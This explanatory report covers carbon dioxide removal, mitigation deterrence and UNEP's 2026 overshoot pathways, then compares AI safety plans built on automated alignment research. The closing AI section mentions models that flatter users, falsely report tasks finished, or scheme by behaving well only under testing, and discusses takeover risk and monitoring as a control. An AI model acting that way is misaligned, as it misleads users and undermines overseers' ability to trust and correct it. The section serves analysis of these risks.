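Five years later, the same four researchers ran two experiments and found that this time, discussing carbon dioxide removal did not reduce support for climate policy. CLOSUP's *U-M study finds discussing carbon dioxide removal does not limit climate policy*, a University of Michigan announcement, describes the experiments.

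A much larger experiment, reported in *Presenting Balanced Geoengineering Information Has Little Effect on Mitigation Engagement* (2022), also found very little effect. Researchers used Facebook to reach about 340,000 people and presented information about carbon removal or solar geoengineering (cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight). They then observed whether people engaged with a large American environmental group, rather than asking for their opinions. For the most part, the information neither attracted people to the group's cause nor put them off.

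The sample was large enough to detect even a small average effect, which makes this the strongest of the null results. But engaging with a campaign group on Facebook takes almost no effort and is quite different from voting for a fuel tax. The information was also balanced, whereas an oil company's advertisement about removal would not be.

Workshops in Britain suggest that existing doubts about emission cuts can lead people to choose removal, rather than the promise of removal weakening their support for cuts. *Carbon removal support is tempered by concerns* reports that most groups and individual participants chose scenarios with a lot of removal and few emission cuts, mainly because they had doubts about the cuts. They saw cutting emissions as a burden on ordinary people, who already had enough to worry about.

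All these studies are about the public, whereas the argument for deterrence is mostly about ministers, companies and their advisers. A null result among Facebook users is good evidence that removal has not made the public complacent, but we can learn little from it about how a finance ministry would choose between paying for heat pumps this year and assuming direct air capture in 2050.

### Planning for removals that may fail

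Grant and colleagues studied the same choice with a model. They used TIAM-Grantham, an integrated assessment model at Imperial College London, to find pathways that kept warming to about 1.75 °C with a two-in-three chance. With a discount rate of 5%, the results for the 2020s were very different with and without removal:

| | With removal | Without removal |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in CO2 emissions during the 2020s | 2.9% a year | 10.9% a year |
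| CO2 emissions in 2030 | 28.6 billion tonnes | 12.1 billion tonnes |
| New renewable power | 330 GW a year | 930 GW a year |

Over the century, the pathways with carbon removal cost about 1% of world income, and those without it about 3%. Without removal, the cost peaks at 5–6% in the mid-2030s, which gives governments a strong incentive to believe that removal will work.

Grant's team then treated future removal as uncertain. In the new runs, it either becomes available after 2030 or never does, and the solver has to set its cuts for the 2020s before the outcome is known. Even a small chance of failure led to much deeper cuts. With a 20% chance of failure, emissions in 2030 should be about 12 billion tonnes, roughly 17 billion lower than if removal were certain and almost the same as in the pathway without any removal.

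A simple calculation shows why. In the earlier example, a planner could cut a tonne in 2025 for $50 or remove it in 2080 for the equivalent of $14 today. Suppose removal fails with probability q, and the planner then has to make up for the tonne in some other way, at a cost of F in today's money. Cutting now is cheaper on average when

(1 − q) · 14 + q · F > 50

which means that q must be greater than 36 / (F − 14). If F is $200, cutting now is the better choice once the chance of failure passes about 19%. If F is $1,000, the threshold is about 4%. If nothing can make up for the tonne and the planner refuses to miss the goal, then F has no limit and even a tiny chance of failure is enough.

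The 1.75 °C runs came close to the last case. When they relied on removal in the 2020s and removal then failed, the solver found no solution, so it had to avoid that situation however unlikely failure was. Carbon Brief's *Emissions should fall ‘twice as fast’ in case negative emissions fail* (2021), an article by the same researchers, reports that even a 10% chance of failure raised the emissions cut by 2030 from 30% to 70%.

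The figure of 17 billion tonnes depends on treating 1.75 °C as a limit the world must not pass. A government that would accept slightly more warming at some price would cut less. With a 2 °C goal, the failure of carbon removal was expensive, but the solver could still find a route, and the extra cuts depended less on the odds of failure. Across the cases that Grant's team studied, a 20% chance of failure added between 3 and 17 billion tonnes to the cut needed in 2030. Even 3 billion tonnes is a large change for one assumption to make, and most published pathways leave out this uncertainty.

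They also modelled a world in which planners assume every decade that large-scale removal will arrive in the next one, and it never does. Emissions fall by only about 25% in the 2020s, the world overshoots its carbon budget by more than 400 billion tonnes, and warming exceeds the goal by 0.2 to 0.3 °C.

These runs show how much damage deterrence could do, but not whether it happens, because the researchers wrote it into the scenario. McLaren (2020) also produced an estimate, in a separate paper on what he called "carbon at risk". He deliberately used plausible worst cases, because nobody can go back and make the early cuts once removal has failed. *Beyond 'doing both'* (2026), an article on how people talk about removal, cites both papers for the claim that deterrence "could be causing" an overshoot of 0.3 to 1.5 °C, but they support a claim about what could happen if removal fails, not about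 what is already happening.

Actual emissions are also well above those in the pathway with removal. In that pathway, emissions fall by 2.9% a year, from about 38 billion tonnes in 2020 to roughly 33 billion in 2025. The world now emits about 40 billion. Governments have cut far less than even the most removal-dependent pathways of this kind require, so the pathways alone can't explain the delay. At most, the prospect of removal made a delay with other causes seem more acceptable.

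### What governments have pledged

*The CDR gap* (Lamb, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal*, compares the CO2 removal in national climate plans with the median of the Highest Ambition scenarios. People remove about 2.2 billion tonnes of CO2 a year today.

| | 2030 | 2035 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledged by governments | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Needed in the scenarios | 2.9 | 3.9 | 8.8 |
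| Gap (rounded) | 0.3 | 1.2 | 5.2 |

Between now and 2050 the scenarios add 6.6 billion tonnes of removal a year, and governments have pledged about a fifth of that increase, 1.4 billion. The plans that countries submitted in 2025 hardly changed this gap. The largest change came from the United States, which formally left the Paris Agreement in January 2026. Lamb and colleagues no longer count its net-zero target, which alone lowers the pledges for 2050 by about 0.7 billion tonnes.

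The gap is strong evidence that the removals in the pathways are not on track to happen. It is less clear whether it also supports the claim that governments cut emissions less because they expected removal later. A government that relied on removal as a substitute for cuts would presumably include a lot of it in its plan, and most governments have included very little. They also haven't cut emissions as the scenarios require, so the removals they have promised would not make up for the shortfall.

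The plans are too vague to settle the question, though. Countries usually pledge a net figure, and no rule under the Paris Agreement requires them to say how much of it will come from removal. Lamb and colleagues had to estimate the amounts, and official figures can conflict. Indonesia's 2025 plan, for example, puts its emissions from forests and land in 2019 at 221 million tonnes, while an official report from less than a year earlier gives 819 million. Chatham House cites research that found only 31 countries with long-term strategies detailed enough to calculate a quantity of removal. A government can therefore count on removal without publishing a number, and hope that other countries will supply it.

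Lamb and colleagues also calculated that if countries put off ambitious cuts by ten years and still want to return to 1.5 °C, they would have to remove 1,005 billion tonnes by 2100 instead of 841 billion. The extra removal would have to come from novel methods, because available land limits the conventional ones. Warming would stay above 1.5 °C for 68 years rather than 55.

### Other reasons for delay

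Governments were slow to cut emissions long before anyone proposed BECCS in 2001. At the Rio summit in 1992, President George H. W. Bush said the American way of life was not up for negotiation. Cutting emissions costs money now, most of the benefit goes to other countries and later generations, and each country gains if the others do the work. These reasons would explain a good deal of delay even if no one had thought of removing CO2.

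McLaren and Markusson can answer that earlier promises, such as nuclear power and CCS, had the same effect in the 1990s. That may be right, but it makes their claim harder to test, because some promising technology is always available and there is no period without a promise to compare with the others.

Targets also became stricter after removal became prominent. Many governments adopted net-zero targets after the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5 °C. Britain's 2008 climate law required emissions in 2050 to be 80% below 1990 levels, and in 2019 Parliament raised the target to net zero. The new target could allow more emissions than the old one only if Britain planned to remove more than a fifth of its 1990 emissions. Without removal, few governments could have promised net zero.

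Stricter targets weigh against the view that the prospect of removal simply made governments less ambitious. But governments can set stricter targets without cutting emissions faster, and a target for 2050 requires little of the ministers who announce it.

Leaving removal out of the pathways, as Kruger, Geden and Rayner proposed, would have caused problems too. Grant and colleagues did not model a 1.5 °C goal because it is so difficult to reach without removal. A reader of scenarios without removal might conclude that the goal was already lost, or that the world could reach net zero without anyone building a removal industry. C2G's *Carbon Removal*, an article by researchers who ran workshops on this question, reports that participants feared "throwing out the baby with the bath water". Policymakers might refuse to support removal for fear of weakening emission cuts, and then lack it when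 they needed it.

Some interests do favour removal for the reason critics suspect. Chatham House describes reports that, when governments met to approve the wording of the IPCC's 2023 summary, a group led by Saudi Arabia pushed for more emphasis on carbon removal and CCS, while France and Germany warned that large-scale removal was unproven and risky. This shows that oil producers expected to benefit from the promise of removal, but not that the promise changed what any other government did.

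### Why the question is hard to settle

To measure deterrence, a researcher would need to know how fast governments would have cut emissions if nobody had ever proposed large-scale removal. Researchers cannot observe this, because removal has been part of climate planning everywhere.

Comparing countries doesn't help much. Chatham House finds that members of the G20, a group of the largest economies, tend to rely more on engineered removal if their climate targets are more ambitious. This may only be because a country aiming for net zero has to plan for its last few emissions, while a country with a weaker target doesn't, so the pattern doesn't prove that removal encourages ambition.

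Comparing periods is no easier, because delay itself increases the need for removal, as it did in the IEA's successive net-zero scenarios. Removal and delay would therefore rise together even if ministers had ignored the pathways.

Carton, Hougaard and colleagues (2023), in *Is Carbon Removal Delaying Emission Reductions?*, reviewed the research and found that deterrence is a commonly recognised feature of modelled pathways. Researchers disagree about whether it happens in the real world, partly because they study different things. Those who study individuals, for example through surveys, tend to find little deterrence, while those who study the economic and political interests behind removal are more likely to find it. Carton and colleagues prefer the second, broader approach and want more studies of those interests.

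The broader approach looks at the people who make the decisions, which surveys of the public do not, but almost any delay can be interpreted as support for it. The most useful evidence would be documents from particular decisions, such as a permit for a power station or an airport, showing that officials allowed more emissions because they expected removal later. Capture-ready power stations come closest to providing this, since the promise of capture was part of the project, but some governments would probably have approved the plants anyway.

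### Separate targets for cuts and removals

Most climate targets are net, so a government can meet them through any mixture of cuts and removals. Suppose a country that emits 100 million tonnes of CO2 a year aims for net zero in 2050, with 10 million tonnes of remaining emissions balanced by 10 million tonnes of removal. If it falls behind on its cuts, it can raise both figures to 30 million tonnes without changing its official target. If it then removes only 10 million, its net emissions will be 20 million tonnes.

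With separate targets, the government sets one limit for emissions and another target for removals. Here it would have to cut emissions to 10 million tonnes however much removal it expected. If removal failed completely, the country would emit 10 million tonnes, not 30 million. If it removed 30 million tonnes, it would take 20 million more out of the air than it emitted.

Grant and colleagues modelled the favourable version, in which countries worldwide cut emissions in the 2020s as if removal would never work, and treat it as an addition when it does. By 2100 the world has removed about 825 billion tonnes and warming is about 1.2 °C. The total cost is about 20% higher than for a pathway to 1.75 °C without any removal. Governments have not made the cuts in the 2020s that the pathway starts with, so it is now out of date, but the principle doesn't depend on the starting year.

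Ampah, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling carbon removal without delaying emission reductions*, think removal could either prolong fossil fuel use or help the world reach net zero sooner, depending on policy design. They recommend that governments require both emission cuts and near-term removals, each under its own rules. Höglund, Mitchell-Larson and Delerce (2023) list 12 ways to reduce the risk that removal delays emission cuts in *How to avoid carbon removal delaying emissions reductions*, a report from Carbon Gap, a group that advocates removal.

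Separate targets for emissions and removals give governments less flexibility. If removal becomes cheap and reliable, a country may have to pay for expensive cuts in aviation when it could have removed the same CO2 for less. A government can also set a weak limit for emissions and present it as caution, but voters and other countries can at least see from the separate figure how much it plans to emit, which they can't see from a net target.

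Few governments have tried this. The European Union has a target for its forests and other land to absorb a net 310 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent in 2030, 53 million more than the recent average. The target leaves out direct air capture and BECCS, and as a net figure it combines the CO2 that land absorbs with the CO2 it releases. Europe's forests have been absorbing less, partly because of drought, pests, fires and heavier logging, so the target may be hard to meet.

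Returning to 1.5 °C after an overshoot also requires net-negative emissions. Lamb and colleagues found that a few governments have said they intend to reach net-negative emissions, but none has set a specific target.

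## What happened to the pathways when emissions did not fall?

Modellers kept the goal of 1.5 °C in 2100 and changed the pathways to it. Each new set of pathways starts from higher emissions than the previous set had assumed, so it must include faster cuts, a higher temperature peak, more carbon removal, or a combination of these.

### Why a late start changes the route

Suppose the world emits 40 billion tonnes of CO2 a year and can emit another 400 billion tonnes and stay within its limit. If emissions start falling in a straight line now, they can take 20 years to reach zero. The table compares this path with two responses that begin after five years of level emissions.

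| | Start now | Wait five years, keep to the budget | Wait five years, cut at the original pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cut (billion tonnes) | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Years until emissions reach zero | 20 | 15 | 25 |
| Total emitted (billion tonnes) | 400 | 400 | 600 |
| Removal needed to undo the excess (billion tonnes) | 0 | 0 | 200 |

If the world waits five years to start cutting emissions, it must either cut twice as fast or remove 200 billion tonnes of CO2 later. After ten years the carbon budget is gone, and no cuts are fast enough to stay within it. Modellers who still want a pathway to the same temperature must then allow warming to overshoot it, and every further year of emissions makes the overshoot larger. The IEA's net-zero scenario changed in this way between 2021 and 2026.

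The starting point can also get worse when researchers correct their estimates of past emissions. Mail & Guardian's *Off target* (2025) gives UNEP's estimate for 2024 at the time as 57.7 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases. A year later, UNEP put the 2024 figure at about 58.5 billion. According to Geo News' *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026), Anne Olhoff, a co-author of the 2026 report, said the latest outlook for warming is worse than the previous one because of such revisions and the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement.

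### The yearly cut in the Emissions Gap Reports

Each year, UNEP's Emissions Gap Report estimates the emissions gap, which is the difference between the emissions that countries have pledged and those in pathways that meet the Paris goal. In 2026, UNEP changed the benchmark pathway it uses for this comparison.

The older benchmark came from the scenarios in the IPCC's 2022 assessment, in which ambitious cuts begin around 2020. Emissions had to fall to 43% below their 2019 level by 2030, or by 5.0% a year. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) still used these scenarios, and found that emissions needed to be 55% below their 2019 level by 2035.

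By then emissions had risen for most of the period in which they were supposed to fall. UNEP's figures put emissions at 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, after growth of about 0.8% a year, so they were about 56 billion in 2019. The two middle rows of the table use that 2019 estimate to show roughly what the old benchmark would now require.

| Benchmark | Cuts start | Yearly cut needed |
|---|---|---|
| Old: 43% below 2019 by 2030 | 2019 | 5.0% |
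| Old: 43% below 2019 by 2030 | 2025 | Over 11% |
| Old: 55% below 2019 by 2035 | 2025 | About 8% |
| New: 45% below 2025 by 2035 | 2025 | 5.7% |

Six years of delay would have raised the required yearly cut from 5% to at least 8%, but the new benchmark needs only 5.7% because the modellers let warming peak higher and then come down. Someone who compared only the official figures, 5.0% and 5.7%, would miss most of the effect of the delay.

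### The 2026 report

UNEP published its seventeenth Emissions Gap Report, *The Point of Return*, on 21 October 2026. According to the executive summary, as reprinted by Desdemona Despair, the opportunity to meet the goal with "no or limited" overshoot "has been lost" because of decades of insufficient cuts.

In place of the old benchmark, UNEP uses what it calls the lowest 1.5 °C overshoot scenario. Warming peaks at 1.7–1.8 °C around the middle of the century, and CO2 emissions reach net zero at about the same time, in 2050 (the models range from 2046 to 2058). Compared with 2025, total greenhouse gas emissions must be:

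- 18% lower by 2030, with a range of 15–36%
- 45% lower by 2035, with a range of 30–60%
- 69% lower by 2040, with a range of 60–76%

If countries fully carry out their latest pledges, emissions will fall by 5–8% by 2030 and 11–15% by 2035. That is 1.2–1.6% a year, about a quarter of the rate in the scenario.

In a thread of posts, Joeri Rogelj, who contributed to the UNEP report, describes how the modellers chose the new pathways (Rogelj, 2026). They excluded pathways in which wind, solar, nuclear and hydro power or underground CO2 storage grow faster in the near term than current trends and planned projects suggest. They also limited bioenergy and CO2 storage, and set limits to protect food supplies and wildlife. These rules address much of the earlier criticism of the models. They also exclude some pathways that older studies would have counted, so part of the rise in the lowest peak, from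 1.6 °C to 1.7–1.8 °C, may come from stricter modelling rather than from the delay in cutting emissions.

To return to 1.5 °C by 2100, people would have to remove roughly 320 billion tonnes of CO2 from the air and store it permanently. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) puts this at about eight years of emissions at the 2024 rate. UNEP says it is uncertain whether the world can do this, for social, economic and technical reasons.

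Removing 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide lowers the temperature by about 0.16 °C, at 0.05 °C for every 100 billion tonnes, but returning from 1.75 °C to 1.5 °C takes 0.25 °C of cooling. Part of the difference arises because the peak is quoted at two-in-three odds and the return to 1.5 °C at only about even odds. At even odds, the peak would be lower. Cuts in methane can supply some of the remaining cooling. Even if every country followed the scenario exactly, there would be about a one-in-two chance of missing 1.5 °C in 2100.

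The new scenario was already slightly out of date when UNEP published it. It assumes that stringent cuts began in 2025, but emissions that year were about the same as in 2024. Carbon Brief reports that fossil-fuel emissions rose by 0.4–1.1%. If emissions stay level in 2026 too, countries will have nine years left to cut them by 45%, which requires cuts of about 6.4% a year.

### What ten more years of delay would do

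The Highest Ambition scenarios of Gidden and colleagues have a counterpart in which countries only follow their existing targets until 2035 and then cut as fast as they can. The same teams ran both with the same models, so the comparison isolates the effect of delay better than a comparison of scenarios from different years. Gidden and colleagues found these differences:

| | Immediate cuts | Ten-year delay |
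|---|---|---|
| Peak warming, range across models | 1.7–1.8 °C | 1.7–2.0 °C |
| Removal in 2050 (billion tonnes a year) | 8.8 | 7.0 |
| Removal in 2100 (billion tonnes a year) | 15.3 | 23.6 |
| Novel removal in 2100 (billion tonnes a year) | 9.0 | 16.7 |
| CO2 injected underground in 2100 (billion tonnes a year) | 7.5 | 15.1 |
| CO2 stored underground by 2100 (billion tonnes) | 376 | 603 |

Across the models, delay raises peak warming by about 0.15 °C. Median removal in 2050 is lower in the delayed scenarios than in the immediate ones, so a government that looked no further than its 2050 target could conclude that waiting reduces the need for removal. But between net zero and 2100, median removal is about 28% higher in the delayed scenarios, mostly through novel methods. In 2100 these scenarios use a median of 5.4% of the world's final energy to capture, remove and store carbon, and as much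 as 17% in one model.

Most of the extra CO2 comes after the delay has ended. If emissions follow straight lines between the median values, the delayed scenarios emit about 60 billion tonnes more than the immediate ones by 2035, and roughly another 140 billion between 2035 and 2050. One likely reason is that power stations, vehicles and boilers bought during the delay keep running afterwards. These 200 billion tonnes would cause about 0.1 °C of the additional warming, and higher emissions of methane and other gases probably cause much of the rest.

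The delayed scenarios are also optimistic about 2035. They assume that after ten years of doing no more than they had promised, all countries suddenly do everything the modellers consider feasible. Net CO2 emissions then fall for 15 years by about 1.7 billion tonnes a year, nearly as much as they fell in the pandemic year of 2020. If governments waited longer or did less, the peak would be higher still.

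### Can the world count on coming back?

In *Overconfidence in climate overshoot* (*Nature*, 2024), Schleussner, Ganti and colleagues examined pathways that exceed a temperature limit and later return to it. They concluded that nobody can be confident of bringing temperatures back down as quickly as these pathways assume.

The climate may respond more strongly to emissions than the middle estimate suggests. Warming would then peak higher, and feedbacks such as carbon escaping from thawing permafrost could keep it rising after people stopped adding CO2. To guard against this, the world would need the capacity to remove several hundred billion tonnes of CO2 more than the standard pathways include. A simple calculation gives the same order of magnitude. If warming peaked at 1.9 °C instead of the 1.7 °C planners expected, reversing the extra 0.2 °C would take about 400 billion tonnes, more than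 UNEP's total of 320 billion.

Second, limits on land, cost and technology may prevent even the planned amount of removal. A planner who relies on the return therefore needs the most removal when the climate has turned out worst, and may not get even the planned amount. This resembles the case in the earlier table of reserves and plans where removal fails and the budget proves too small.

A return to 1.5 °C would also not restore the world as it was before the overshoot. Schleussner and colleagues found that global and regional climate after an overshoot differs from the climate without one. Ice sheets that have begun to melt respond over centuries, so seas keep rising after the air cools, and extinct species do not come back. Newcastle University (2026), summarising UNEP's separate September 2026 report on overshoot, describes the consequence as certain, irreversible losses, with some communities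 forced to move.

Overshoot can also make it harder to bring temperatures back down. Debra Roberts, a former co-chair of an IPCC working group, said that biodiversity loss would reduce people's ability to take carbon out of the air, as Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares* reports. Forests that burn or die of drought during the overshoot can't remove the carbon that the pathway assumes they will.

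Schleussner and colleagues also found that falling temperatures would reduce long-term risks, including sea-level rise, compared with temperatures that only stopped rising. But people now planning sea walls or deciding where to build can't safely assume that warming will reverse many decades from now.

### Is the goal still useful?

UN officials argue that the 1.5 °C goal should stay. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said that overshoot is not surrender and that governments can still keep it small and short, according to The Brussels Times' *‘Overshoot is not surrender’* (2026). Damage increases with every fraction of a degree and every year above 1.5 °C, so missing the limit is no reason to stop cutting emissions. In material produced with its September report, UNEP called a pathway in which warming overshoots, peaks and declines the "best remaining option", according to Eos'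 *The World Will Overshoot 1.5°C and Must Now Remove Carbon*.

The goal also gives governments dates and quantities to aim at. UNEP derived benchmarks from the new scenario, such as a fall of at least 75% in coal-fired electricity by 2035 and a tripling of renewable capacity over the same period. A minister could not work out how fast to close coal plants from a general wish for less warming. UNEP also cites more than 220 evaluations of climate policies. Policies for the electricity sector cut emissions by an average of 9% compared with what would have happened without them, and carbon taxes and trading schemes cut them by 5–13%. This is good evidence that governments can cut emissions when they try, but weaker evidence that the goal itself led to cuts, since governments might have adopted many of these policies for other reasons.

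A sceptic can answer that a goal is hard to fail if modellers draw a new pathway whenever emissions exceed the old one, so that 1.5 °C remains officially possible. In the 2026 report, the gap between countries' pledges and the 1.5 °C pathway in 2035 is 16 billion tonnes. Under the old benchmark it would have been 25 billion. Emissions cuts do not account for the difference, and Rogelj warned that the smaller gap is "NOT a sign of progress", because the benchmark had got worse.

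The gap between countries' pledges and their policies also appears to have narrowed. According to Mail & Guardian, this is largely because UNEP stopped counting the American pledge after the United States left the Paris Agreement. Both measures improved because of bad news, so they are poor guides to progress unless readers know why they changed.

The meaning of the goal has changed too. In the pathways with no or limited overshoot, 1.5 °C was roughly the highest temperature the world would reach. In the new scenario, it is the temperature in 2100, after several decades of higher temperatures. This change led to opposite readings of the same report. Common Dreams' *'We Must Pull Out All the Stops'* (2026) called the target "dead" in its headline, and *Climate* (2026), from UNRIC, the UN's information centre for western Europe, called the goal "no longer viable" in its headline. But Guterres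 told governments that the goal could still be met by the end of the century.

The charge of concealment doesn't fit UNEP well, though. It announced the failure in the first lines of its summary and drew the old and new pathways in the same chart, with the larger gap stated beside them. Readers are more likely to be misled when a government or company quotes only the latest benchmark, or says that 1.5 °C remains within reach without giving the peak warming and the amount of carbon removal involved. People who expect later removal to repair the damage may then feel less urgency to cut emissions, a concern known as mitigation deterrence.

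Being open about failure also carries a risk. Climate Analytics' *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026) criticised the September report for analysing the problem at length while saying little about phasing out fossil fuels. On this view, people who hear mainly that overshoot is inevitable may decide that cuts no longer matter. Climate Analytics doesn't dispute that warming will pass 1.5 °C, and its criticism is about what governments should do next.

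Setting a ceiling on peak warming in advance could keep the goal while limiting how far modellers can change the pathway. The Paris Agreement already has such a ceiling, "well below 2 °C", which Gidden and colleagues interpret as a median peak of at most 1.8 °C. Some of their delayed scenarios exceed that limit, peaking at up to 2.0 °C, even though warming still returns to 1.5 °C. The lowest peak is now 1.7–1.8 °C and rises by about 0.1 °C for every five years of present emissions, which leaves room for perhaps one more revision of this size.

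## Which AI safety plans depend on unproven techniques?

Most published plans for making very capable AI safe rely on automated alignment research, which means using AI systems to work out how to make later ones safe. Like carbon removal, the technique has worked in small trials, but nobody has shown that it works at the scale or on the kind of problem the plans require. The plans differ mainly in how much time they leave for it and in what people would do if it failed.

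### What is automated alignment research?

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic first train a language model to predict text. They then adjust the model with feedback, much of it from people who compare answers and pick the better one, so it produces more of what people approve of. Approval is an imperfect guide even today. For example, some models agree with a user's mistaken opinion or report that a task is finished when it isn't.

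The problem would be worse with superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task. If people can't follow the system's work, they can't reliably mark the better answer. Researchers worry most about scheming, in which a system covertly pursues its own aim and behaves well while people are testing it.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the British government's AI Security Institute, describe the usual proposal for automating the work:

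1. Developers build AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The agents can run alignment experiments, and the developers confirm that they are not scheming.
2. The agents gather evidence that the next, more capable generation is safe. With each generation, they do more of the research and people do less.
3. Once the agents outperform people at all the relevant tasks, people hand over the main responsibility to them.

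Each generation of AI supplies the evidence about the next, so the plan depends on a chain of judgements. If each judgement has a 95% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones were, the chance of getting through ten generations without a mistake is 0.95^10, or about 60%. At 99% it is about 90%. Small differences in reliability therefore have a large effect on the plan's chance of success, and nobody yet knows how to measure them.

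### OpenAI's Superalignment programme

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team's goal was to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. OpenAI admitted that it had no way to steer such a system, and said that existing methods would fail because people could not supervise something much smarter than themselves.

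The team planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, run it on vast amounts of computing power and use it to align more capable systems step by step. Several other techniques had to work before anyone could trust the first such researcher. The team needed AI systems that could help people judge work too difficult for them to check alone, an approach called scalable oversight. It also needed to understand how a model's behaviour carries over from tasks people can check to tasks they can't. It wanted to automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model. Finally, it would train misaligned models on purpose to see whether its tests caught them.

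In 2023 the evidence for this consisted of preliminary experiments and improving ways to measure progress. OpenAI set a demanding standard for success, requiring evidence that would convince other machine learning and safety researchers. If the company did not become highly confident in its solutions, it hoped its findings would let everyone "plan appropriately", but it did not promise to stop building more capable systems.

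The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a *Fortune* article, cites half a dozen anonymous sources who said that the team never got close to that share and that managers repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. One source said nobody had told the team how to count the 20%, which could have meant 5% a year for four years or very little until the last year.

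Even read generously, the promise covered a fixed number of chips, which would become a smaller share of OpenAI's total as it bought more. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

The programme's end is little evidence about whether automated alignment research can work, because the team hardly got the chance to try it. But it shows that a plan can fail before anyone gives its main technique a fair test. Safety researchers need the same chips as the people who build products, and the company decides each quarter who gets them.

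### Company plans since 2024

OpenAI has since set a broader goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026 it said it had reached an earlier stage, an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose what to work on. OpenAI measured this itself, and Help Net Security, a news site, reported that people had to step in during more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours.

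The new goal covers AI research in general, whereas the old one covered only alignment. An automated AI researcher could help with safety, but it could also help to build more capable systems sooner, which would leave the company less time to use it for alignment.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published its technical approach to AI safety in April 2025. It sorted the most serious risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, which arise from interactions among many people and systems, and concentrated on the first two. It planned two defences against misalignment. The first is to train an aligned model, partly by using AI systems to help people judge the model's work. The second is to limit the harm a misaligned model could do, through monitoring and restricted access.

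If its main technique fails, this approach has a second line of defence that doesn't require the model to be aligned. But both lines get harder to maintain as models become more capable than the people and systems that monitor them, so they could fail at about the same time.

### Plans for more or less time

In October 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, which sorts possible responses by how much governments and companies are willing to do. The important quantity in these plans is lead time, meaning how long developers can spend on safety before a competitor overtakes them.

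| Plan | Who makes time for safety work | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company, which uses up its lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company, with limited computing power | Very little |
| E | Almost nobody | None |

Greenblatt estimated the risk that AI systems take control from people at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These numbers are one researcher's judgement, unsupported by any calculation or past record. The comparison is more useful than either number because both estimates assume the same view of the technical problem. By his estimate, political will and time change the risk about elevenfold. He still concluded, after weighing how likely each situation was, that researchers should concentrate on Plans C and D.

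Plans C and D both aim for a handoff, in which people turn over the management of AI development to AI systems. These plans therefore rely heavily on automated research and leave people little time to check it.

### AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, a detailed story of how the most cooperative plan might go. The group calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". Like the 1.5 °C pathways, it is a scenario that works back from a goal.

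*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, describes the plan's main steps. The United States and China agree to limit AI development, and each lets the other inspect its chips and data centres. During the early 2030s they raise the capability limit together. In the mid-2030s they pause at systems about as good as the best human experts, and keep them in closely guarded data centres. These systems then spend years on alignment research.

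Alexander says that this stage has a bootstrapping problem, because nobody can be sure that the AI systems doing the research are safe. People first use whatever good work they can get from the systems to make them trustworthy enough to do honest alignment research. Then they can put tens of billions of researcher-years into alignment. Once people are very sure that the systems are aligned, perhaps around 2040, they give them the final say over the most dangerous powers of government, such as nuclear weapons. Elected and other leaders continue to make day-to-day policy.

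Kokotajlo was cautious about the technique in an interview for the 80,000 Hours Podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). He thought that a decade of research by people alone would probably not be enough, but that a billion AI researchers might plausibly finish in a few years if they were as good as people, thought 100 times faster and were already aligned. The second estimate applies only if the first half of the bootstrapping has already succeeded.

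If alignment stays unsolved, the pause can continue indefinitely. That is a much better fallback than OpenAI offered in 2023, but Alexander gives several reasons why countries can't rely on a very long pause:

- Agreements between rivals break down. The main nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow held for a few decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran for barely two years.
- The scenario allows for about 1.5% of existing chips staying hidden. A country could use them to build a dangerous system in secret, which the group thinks would take a little over ten years.
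- Chips and methods improve every year, so smaller and smaller groups could eventually build such a system.

For these reasons he wants the work finished within a decade or two. In the scenario, if the agreement broke down, countries would have to destroy the data centres they had built since it was made, just when they trusted each other least, so that a new race would start from roughly where the old one stopped.

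The group puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5–20%. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo estimates a 15% risk of total catastrophe. Multiplying the group's range by the remaining 85% gives a chance of roughly 4–17% that the world follows such a plan and avoids catastrophe. Greenblatt's 7% estimate covers only AI takeover, while Kokotajlo's 15% is broader, so the two don't necessarily conflict. Asked for his overall view, Kokotajlo said he did not expect people to solve these problems in time.

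### The handoff with only a few months' lead

Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen wrote a supplement to the scenario that covers the much less favourable Plan C. An *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum lists both among the scenario's six authors. They call the supplement a very rough draft. An independent reader's summary, the *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, describes its phases.

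A responsible company leads its competitors by one to twelve months. It keeps building more capable systems until they could, with some further work, automate AI research and safety research. Then it pauses and spends most of its lead making those systems trustworthy. Finally, it hands them nearly all the work of designing their successors, along with the important strategic decisions.

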